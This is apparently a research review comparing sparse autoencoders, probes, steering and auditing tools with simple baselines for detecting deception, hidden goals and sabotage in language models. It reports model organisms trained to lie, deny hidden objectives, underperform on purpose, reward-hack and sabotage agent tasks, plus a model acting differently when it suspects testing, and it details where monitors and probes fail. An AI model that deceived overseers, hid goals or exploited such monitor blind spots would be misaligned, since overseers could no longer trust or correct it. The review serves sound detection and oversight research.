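This probably reflects how the texts were made. A language model that has to include a concept in a text tends to name it, or at least use its typical vocabulary. Hard negatives don't fully prevent this. A text about tree roots and a text about square roots both contain "root", but the first is likely to mention soil and the second an equation, and a word counter can learn to use those words instead.

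A high score on AxBench thus shows that a method can recognise topics visible in the wording, but not that it can find anything the text leaves out, such as whether the writer believes the text. A method that could do so would also gain little on this test, since even a perfect detector would beat the word counter by only 0.086. Failure is more informative, because a plain SAE latent that misses a concept a word counter can find is unlikely to be reliable for subtler ones.

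The word counter is also a useful check on other test sets. If it separates the honest and deceptive replies in a test set with an AUROC of 0.9, the two kinds of reply differ in vocabulary, and a probe with the same score may have learned only that difference.

*AxBench* is also limited as a guide to safety work because its concepts come from SAE latents, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that such concepts are often very fine-grained. "Deception" is much broader than "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", and methods could rank differently on broad concepts.

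### A later detector that beat SAEs by clustering

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning has the best detection result among later methods that, like SAEs, learn their units without labels. It processes activations one at a time. If an activation is within a set distance of a stored one, it joins that one's region. Otherwise it becomes the centre of a new region. A smaller distance gives more regions, and the process stops when a whole batch of text produces no new ones. To detect a concept, Rumbelow chose the region that best separated the 144 training examples, as SAE-A does with latents.

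On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, grouping similar activations into regions reached an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A, and building the regions took about a thousand times less text than training the SAE. If this simpler method works better, decomposing activations into SAE latents isn't helping with this task.

The result is less impressive against the other baselines. On the same layer, the word counter scored 0.931 and the linear probe 0.946. The 0.937 is also the best score from ten versions of the method, which combined five distance thresholds with two ways of representing a region. The other nine scored between 0.832 and 0.930, all below the word counter. Picking the best version after seeing the test scores tends to overstate how well a method works, and a lead of 0.006 over the word counter is small enough for that to matter.

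### Steering is a different claim

To steer a model, researchers typically add a multiple of a concept's direction to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength. Steering with an SAE instead raises the value of one latent, which pushes the activations along that latent's decoder vector. The baseline is to prompt the model to include the concept.

A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a model steered towards alcohol that was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer got 2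 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

In AxBench's steering tests, prompting averaged 0.894 and the plain SAE averaged 0.165. SAE-A did no better, at 0.157, although its latents were much better detectors. The linear probe ranked second at detection but last at steering, with 0.098.

A good detector can be a bad steering direction. As a toy example, suppose a concept of strength s affects only the first of two activations, while unrelated noise n affects both equally, so that h = (s + n, n). The probe w = (1, −1) subtracts the noise and measures s perfectly. But adding w to the activations also lowers the second one, which has nothing to do with the concept. The right direction for steering is (1, 0), which is a worse detector because it leaves the noise in. A method's steering score is therefore only weak evidence about whether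 it would work as an alarm.

### Rebuttals from defenders of SAEs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the wrong latents were used for steering in AxBench. They distinguish input latents, which respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which change what the model writes next. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model only repeated "school". Amplifying a latent in layer 22 produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

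Their output score measures this effect with little compute. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent, and measure how much more probable this makes the words associated with its decoder vector. In a random sample of latents from every layer, few scored high as both input and output latents. Early layers had mostly input latents and late layers mostly output latents.

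Arad and colleagues then dropped latents with low output scores and repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

(LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.)

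The filtered scores are about three times the original ones, but the filter accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without the filter. They suggest different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. The filtered scores also exclude concepts whose latents fail the filter, whereas the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of the excluded concepts. Even so, Arad and colleagues show that a latent's activity poorly predicts its effect on the model's output, which matters for detectors too. The output score would be a first check on whether a deception latent does more than recognise deception, though it only measures whether the latent promotes certain words.

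Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the labels written by language models with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of each post on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They then took the 50 best matches among tags with at least 50 posts and latents with a high enough output score.

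With these labels, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. Prompting was still better overall, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the SAE nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so much of the gain probably came from better matches between latents and labels. This fits the detection results, where choosing latents with labelled examples also removed most of the deficit.

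The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE in some ways. The procedure picks concepts for which it has found a good latent, while AxBench gives every method a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. But the judge sometimes scored the SAE too low. When they steered a model towards "cavalry" and it wrote about a horse, the judge gave it zero for the concept. Layer 17, which they had kept out of all tuning, showed similar gains to layer 32, so the method isn't tied to one layer. But it failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so it's unclear how far the method extends beyond Gemma. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering.

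Two methods have now beaten prompting at steering. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads a description of the concept and moves the activations in several small steps. On concepts it was not trained on, the network scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.113 against 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, also beat prompting at layer 20 of both models, though its answers on the smaller model were less relevant to the question. Neither method uses an SAE, and Jin and colleagues' network has 97.6 million trainable weights even for the smaller model.

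These wins may not extend to concepts with many possible values, such as animals or countries. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts in four models, and none consistently beat prompting. The ten included SAEs, with latents chosen using labelled examples, but not the two newer steering methods. MAxBench extends AxBench's steering task by testing whether a method can make a model write about the full range of a concept and nothing else, but it doesn't test detection.

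## Do detectors of deception and hidden goals beat cheap alternatives?

These detectors sometimes beat simpler methods. In 2026, new probes caught clearly more sabotage by AI agents than a text monitor with the same low false-alarm rate. The results for hidden goals are less favourable. Checking how close a model is to admitting a lie worked about as well as a probe. AI investigators also uncovered more hidden behaviours with black-box tools, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, than with tools that read its activations. Almost all of these tests used models that researchers had told or trained to misbehave.

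### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. The researchers instruct a model to pretend to be an honest person, then write a simple factual statement into its reply themselves. They repeat this with the same statement after instructing the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe is trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave the last five tokens of the reply out of the training data, so the sentence breaks off before it becomes true or false.

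The replies are identical in both classes, so a word counter would score 0.5 on them. But the probe can still learn to recognise role-play instead of an attempt to mislead someone.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in tests quite unlike its training data. In one, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and then hides this from its manager. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues then applied the same recipe to Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets, with much weaker results. The table gives AUROCs for five of the datasets and the average of all ten. (MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.)

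| Test set | Apollo's instructions | Best-matched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

For the last column, the team wrote 23 pairs of instructions. Most pairs targeted a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The team then picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results, which overstates what a developer could achieve. When the team chose a single pair using held-out examples, the average rose only to 0.721.

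Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and of training facts explained less than 3% each. A commitment that named only "an Apollo-style deception probe" would therefore leave the most important choice unspecified. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations separated honest from deceptive replies, but the probes failed to transfer from one kind of deception to another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to a specific threat, but a developer can do that only if it knows what kind of deception to expect.

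SAEs have not solved this problem. Apollo's linear probes beat its SAE probes, and in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), latents labeled as deception-related failed on clear cases of strategic lying. SAEs did reveal some patterns that separated responses in insider-trading scenarios. The paper leaves open whether the labels were poor or strategic deception is spread over too many latents for any one to capture it.

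### What access to the activations adds

The simple baseline for a deception probe is a text monitor, a language model that reads the transcript. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack and colleagues compared text monitors with and without a probe to measure how much access to the activations improved detection. According to Natarajan and colleagues, this work also confirmed that Apollo-style probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A text monitor can easily recognise a short story, which is a good reason to use one alongside such a probe.

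A probe can score highly without access to the deceiving model's internals. The linear probes in *AgentDecept* used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read transcripts of agents run by Gemini, so any signal they found must have been in the text. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. A similar score for a probe on the deceiving model's own activations therefore wouldn't prove that the probe had found anything a careful reader would miss.

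The same probe's detection rate depended on the threshold. With a false-positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, a third as many.

Text-based baselines can rely on shortcuts too. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers that work from numerical summaries of a text (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*). The classifiers caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. A developer who used the 89% figure as the baseline might reject a detector that was much better.

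### Catching sabotage by AI agents

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) reports the strongest recent result for probes. Its probes are trained to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, to avoid having to judge the model's intentions. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. The earlier conversation or common knowledge determines whether each statement is false, so the same labels work for every model.

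To monitor an agent with these probes, the researchers interrupt it after each action with a question, such as whether it has worked on a hidden side task. They write the answer "No" into the agent's reply and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes". The difference between the two scores is the alarm signal. If the agent has been working on a side task, "No" is the lie and should score higher than "Yes".

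The test agents had an ordinary task, and in some runs they were also told to complete a hidden side task. For comparison, the language model Kimi K3 read each transcript and rated how suspicious each step was. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, another set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

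These small leads grew at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for agents built on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so every detector's false-positive rate could be higher in real use.

The agent's activations might contain a trace of the instruction to sabotage, which the text monitor couldn't read. The scoring partly controls for this, because steps before the sabotage began count as harmless even though the agent had already received the instruction. A probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps. But an agent that sabotaged without being told to would have no such instruction, and nobody knows how well the probes would detect it.

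The text monitors were also weaker than those an AI company could use. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open models because their providers blocked many of the requests, which a company monitoring its own agents could presumably avoid. None of the text monitors saw the agent's reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues left out because they expect it to become a less reliable guide in future models. Reasoning can still be very informative in current models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, that model always revealed the side task in its reasoning on SHADE-Arena with extended thinking on. So the probes have beaten a monitor that reads actions, but they have not been shown to beat the best monitor available today.

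The probes are much cheaper to run, however, and the simplest were often good enough. On most of the larger models, averaged linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the most complex design, a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once. The exception was Kimi K3, where the complex design scored 0.98 and the linear probes 0.89.

### Asking a model about its hidden goal

A text monitor can't tell a lie from the truth if the same words are true from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this case with eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and it denied having any of them. Probes separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the organisms, and 0.83, 0.81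 and 0.63 for the other three.

A simple baseline did as well. After the denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

self-report score = log p(admitting the lie) − log p(denying it)

Suppose the model gives a 20% probability to admitting it lied after a false denial, and 3% after a true denial. It would usually deny lying in both cases, but the scores are log(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 and log(0.03/0.97) = −3.48, so the lie gets the higher score. This baseline needs the model's output probabilities but no activations or training data. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe.

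In another test, hints pushed models to give answers they didn't believe. The probe and self-report both scored near the maximum for Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, while the probe was better on three other models. The probes also beat self-report at catching sabotage with a 1% false-positive rate. So the probes improve on self-report in some settings, but not clearly in the hidden-goal test, where a reader would most expect them to.

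One reason may be that today's model organisms are poor liars. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, so asking "did you just lie?" works far better than it should on a more capable deceiver. If that is right, self-report could fail first as models improve. The hidden-goal test can't settle this because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had also flagged in the model's reasoning, though they removed that reasoning before running the probes.

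The probes also did well on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by judging whether the answers were truthful, so prompting Haiku as a classifier would have matched them almost by definition. The probes are useful here only to someone whose available models all have the same censorship.

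### An auditing game that a search engine could play

Detecting a false denial requires knowing which goal to ask about, but investigators in an alignment audit have to discover the goal themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

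Researchers often cite the game as a success for interpretability because SAEs can help extract the hidden goal. But the investigators also had a dataset containing the documents used to train the goal into the model. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, a small fraction of that dataset was obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search".

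A semantic search converts each document and the query into vectors, then lists the documents with the vectors closest to the query's. A search for "AI systems that exploit their scoring" would find relevant documents even if they used other words. The search doesn't use the model under investigation. Marks later acknowledged that it was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that investigators need interpretability less than he had thought for this kind of task, because training data turned out to be easier to understand without it.

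A search might not find a goal that arose by accident, because ordinary training data would contain no documents describing it, and the DeepMind team doubts that the method would work in a real case. But the success of the SAE-based solutions is also much weaker evidence, because the task was easier than it looked. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a different auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

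### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

With four human teams and one model, the game was too small to show which tools work best, and it can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 model organisms from Llama-3.3-70B and had an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audit each one 16 times with each tool. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests, into four models. These four cover each combination of two ways to teach the behaviour (examples of it or documents describing it) and two ways to teach the model not to confess.

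The agent could always chat with the model. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
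| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that read or change activations helped with the easiest type, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the more effective training against confession, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse than it did with chat alone.

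The comparison isn't quite like for like, because in the three best tools a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent, while the SAE tool showed the agent latents from 50 generic prompts. Without the second model, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than chat. Some of the black-box tools' lead therefore comes from better prompts, which might also make the activations more informative. How well text completion works also depends on how the researchers made the models. It worked in more than 80% of audits when they had trained the behaviour in through documents, which a model can be asked to continue. On the hardest type of model, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

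One case shows why even a tool that clearly helps should be compared with a baseline. A group of the models was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs, whose latents pointed it towards AI policy. It found it in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. For models that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same latents. The benchmark measures the combined performance of the tool and its user, which is also what matters to a developer who relies on such an audit.

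### Models that translate activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. An auditor can give it some activations and ask what secret the model is keeping. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle beat all the other tools that use internals on three tests with secret-keeping models. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three. That method was very simple, as the researchers just had the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "The secret is".

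In AuditBench, oracles were one of the two strongest tools that use model internals, and they outperformed chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. On the AI regulation behaviour, they succeeded in 14 of 16 audits, well ahead of SAEs and just behind the black-box tools.

An oracle can also become unreliable without obvious signs. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the kind of activations an oracle is meant to read can leave it with blind spots for particular concepts, instead of making it a better specialist. An oracle that finds no sign of deception may have lost the ability to report it. A developer would need to test the oracle regularly on activations known to contain the concept of deception.

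### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

The most useful application of interpretability to a real model so far may be one for which nobody built a detector. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

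Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness by steering. For one vector, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations at the end of two sentences, one saying that the assistant is being tested and the other that it is talking with a user. They then subtracted a multiple of this vector from the model's activations at every token while it worked through a scenario. They tried four such pairs of sentences and ten SAE latents related to fiction, fakery or simulation. All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective vector and stayed between 0% and 5% with most of the others.

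As a null control, steering with ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the vector might still contain some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case steering would create the problem instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team and Anthropic both doubt this because the sentences in the pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. The effect was a few percent on scenarios about sabotaging research and zero on scenarios about financial crime.

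The DeepMind team reports that the best vector came from a single contrastive pair and that SAEs did not beat it. Anthropic's own account is slightly more favourable to SAEs. In its longer, multi-turn audits, two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and one of them was an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic also didn't match the strengths of the contrastive and SAE vectors, so their exact ranking means little. But a contrastive pair needs only two sentences and almost no computing, while an SAE for a frontier model takes a great deal, so the pair is preferable if the two methods perform equally well.

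SAEs helped start the investigation. When Anthropic compared an early and a final version of the model, latents for fake and fictional content were among those whose activity on these scenarios had grown most. But the model was also increasingly saying that it was being tested, so reading its answers gave similar evidence.

The same latents made poor detectors. When Anthropic used them to classify 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the latents predicted misbehaviour only weakly among responses that didn't mention testing. The case was persuasive because steering brought out behaviour that anyone can check in a transcript, such as an agent deleting incriminating files. Such evidence avoids Greenblatt's worry that a suspicious internal reading alone won't convince decision-makers, though they must still accept that steering revealed a tendency the model already had.

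### Do results on model organisms carry over to natural misalignment?

Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that hardly any such examples exist for strategic deception, the kind a safety commitment is meant to catch.

Some apparent deception is more like a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice misleads her, but it may not be trying to make her believe anything. A detector of strategic deception would be right to ignore these answers, but a benchmark that labels them deceptive would count that as a miss.

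In other cases, the model may be writing fiction. In one MASK scenario, a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the agent, denied the breach but also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Across MASK scenarios, it nearly always dropped the character when it was afterwards told to stop role-playing. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

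Fine-tuning doesn't remove the difficulty, because it changes a model's behavior but not necessarily its beliefs. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many existing model organisms may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The researchers built 13 new ones and checked each model's written reasoning for the hidden beliefs. They then tested two kinds of probe, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. When they used prompts to make 31 models lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The results were very different for the models trained to lie, and the study concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying.

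Smith and colleagues explain that verifying a model's beliefs in its reasoning selects models that put their deception into words. A detector that recognises only such words could therefore pass the test but miss a model whose plans don't appear in its reasoning.

Researchers can also excuse a bad detector by questioning what the organism believes. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the organism trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not have believed it had this goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but almost any failure could be explained in a similar way. In a fair test, researchers would verify the organism's beliefs before running the detector.

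Another of their organisms suggests how a working detector could miss a real problem. It promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaves normally with users of the free version. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, but only 2% when it gave the same denial to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. A developer who tested only the free version would have missed that the model was ready to mislead paying customers.

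Model organisms may also make detection too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a goal that emerged over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse. Tests on model organisms could therefore overstate or understate how well detectors work, and nobody can tell which error is larger without natural cases to compare.

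Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. They don't claim that the detectors will fail, but they say a developer needs evidence of a useful signal before it takes a costly step such as pausing deployment. Beating a text monitor on model organisms provides part of that evidence, because it shows that a detector can find something that isn't evident from the transcript, though only in a model whose secret was already known.

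## What if there are no labelled examples for a baseline to learn from?

A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has a trustworthy collection of real scheming models (models that pretend to share their developer's goals while pursuing others). A defender of SAEs can therefore reply that the 113 labelled datasets left out the most important job, finding what nobody has labelled. This is a good answer to part of the evidence, but several simple methods also work without labels, and they matched SAEs in the best-known example of this kind and in the most direct recent comparison.

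### Discovery and detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the case for SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. SAEs lost to simple baselines on tasks where researchers chose the concept beforehand, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. They did well on tasks where researchers were looking for the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. "Unknown" means only that the researchers couldn't have named the right concept in advance. It may be a familiar concept such as surprise, which not everyone would expect to predict clicks.

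One of their two main examples is HypotheSAEs, a method that trains an SAE on vectors summarising headlines, keeps the latents that best predict engagement, and has a language model label them. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting short phrases. In the other example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the second line, so it had apparently planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

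Unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. A researcher can have a language model mark every headline about a protest and then compare the clicks. Because this check doesn't use the latent, it works even if the latent missed half of those headlines. If a deception detector misses half of the lies, there is no similar second step to catch them.

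However, the headline example does need labels, because someone recorded the clicks. A search for scheming has no similar record of which models schemed. A safety commitment that names deception has already specified its concept, so deception is a known concept without trustworthy examples, which fits neither of Peng and colleagues' categories well. The 2026 version of their paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, drops the second half of the original title and allows that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too.

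### Marks's objections and the replies from Google DeepMind

Sam Marks is mainly interested in this middle case. After Google DeepMind published its study of harmful requests, Marks objected that the probing test was weak evidence about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe on a few latents might generalise no better than a probe on the raw activations. In his view, the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He would consider the probing test a fair test of interpretability if a person had read the latents and chosen which ones the probe could use.

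He also thought that researchers had chosen tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he explains that ordinary machine learning is very good at turning examples and feedback on behaviour into a model that behaves well, so interpretability will rarely do better on problems that are easy to provoke and to see in a model's outputs. He even counts a linear probe as ordinary machine learning if people use it only as a classifier, because they don't need to understand the model to do so. By that definition, the probes that caught sabotaging agents are not a success for interpretability, but the distinction doesn't matter to a developer who needs a working alarm.

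Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Most of the rest, he thinks, comes from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives several cases where such data is hard or impossible to get:

- All the X-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from a second hospital, so a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Better data might require moving sick patients.
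- A model behaves well until it sees evidence of real deployment that no tester can fake. On every input the developer can create, it behaves exactly like an honest model.
- A model reports what its overseers believe instead of what it believes. The overseers can collect cases where the two differ, but they can't tell which answers are honest.

Neel Nanda replied that the results still counted against SAEs, because safety teams want to detect harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to the linear probe, but he took the clear gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks is right that a perfect SAE might fail the original test. But when Nanda's team tested linear probes on activations rebuilt by the SAE, the probes scored lower, which shows that this SAE left out something the task needed. Nanda agreed that the tasks could be much better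 chosen, and asked for suggestions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the study's two first authors, grouped SAEs with clustering algorithms. He said both give a useful first look at a model or a dataset, but their categories often have odd gaps and boundaries. He thought a method trained on labels would probably do better once a researcher has a hypothesis. He also doubted that SAEs produce better hypotheses than black-box methods, which work with limited access to a model and have no large upfront cost, though he said black-box methods might stop being enough as models improve. Marks agreed with most of this and said he had always treated SAEs as fancy clustering.

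Another participant asked whether missing data would be a real problem if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks makes a similar concession in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, where he advises people outside research to try to get better data first. More effort would probably solve the hospital case, but it can't solve the case of the model that waits for real deployment, though that case assumes a model that no test can ever fool. A milder version did occur in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple steering vector partly got around the problem.

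### Removing gender from a classifier of biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created a small version of the missing-data problem. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

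The classifier got 61.9% of the professions right, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. If a is its percentage accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its percentage accuracy on female professors and male nurses, then (a + b)/2 = 61.9 and (a + 100 − b)/2 = 87.4. This gives a ≈ 99 and b ≈ 25, so the classifier had mostly learned gender.

Their remedy, called SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each latent matters to the classifier:

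effect of latent = loss with the latent set to zero − normal loss

The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so the researchers used gradients to approximate each latent's effect. They then read passages that activated each of the 67 most influential latents, and judged 55 of these latents irrelevant to profession. Some of the 55 promoted language associated with women in women's biographies. The researchers set all 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. They made these changes without using a gender label or a biography of a male nurse.

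*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a much simpler remedy, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and then train an ordinary linear probe. The table gives percentages for both methods. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

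| Method | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7 | – | 89.2 |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5 | – | – |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The post also explains that much of SHIFT's success came from finding words such as "she", which anyone could list without an SAE. Ten of the 55 latents came from the start of the model, where each activation vector represents a single word without its context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

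The baseline won with a classifier trained at layer 1, but Marks and colleagues trained theirs at layer 4, where word deletion did clearly worse than SHIFT with retraining. Someone who had only the biased biographies would have no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better. Still, the task was easy, since a probe trained on the word vectors alone, on a different model, reached 92.7% after the deletions.

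Marks accepted the criticism. He pointed out that an experiment like this can test whether a method works as intended and whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT worked as intended, since the classifier didn't relearn gender after the latents were gone, but it didn't beat the alternatives. Marks also warned against defending SHIFT by arguing that word deletion would fail on harder tasks while SHIFT has no reason to. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might fail on the same tasks. He regarded the results without the ten word-level latents as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more widely.

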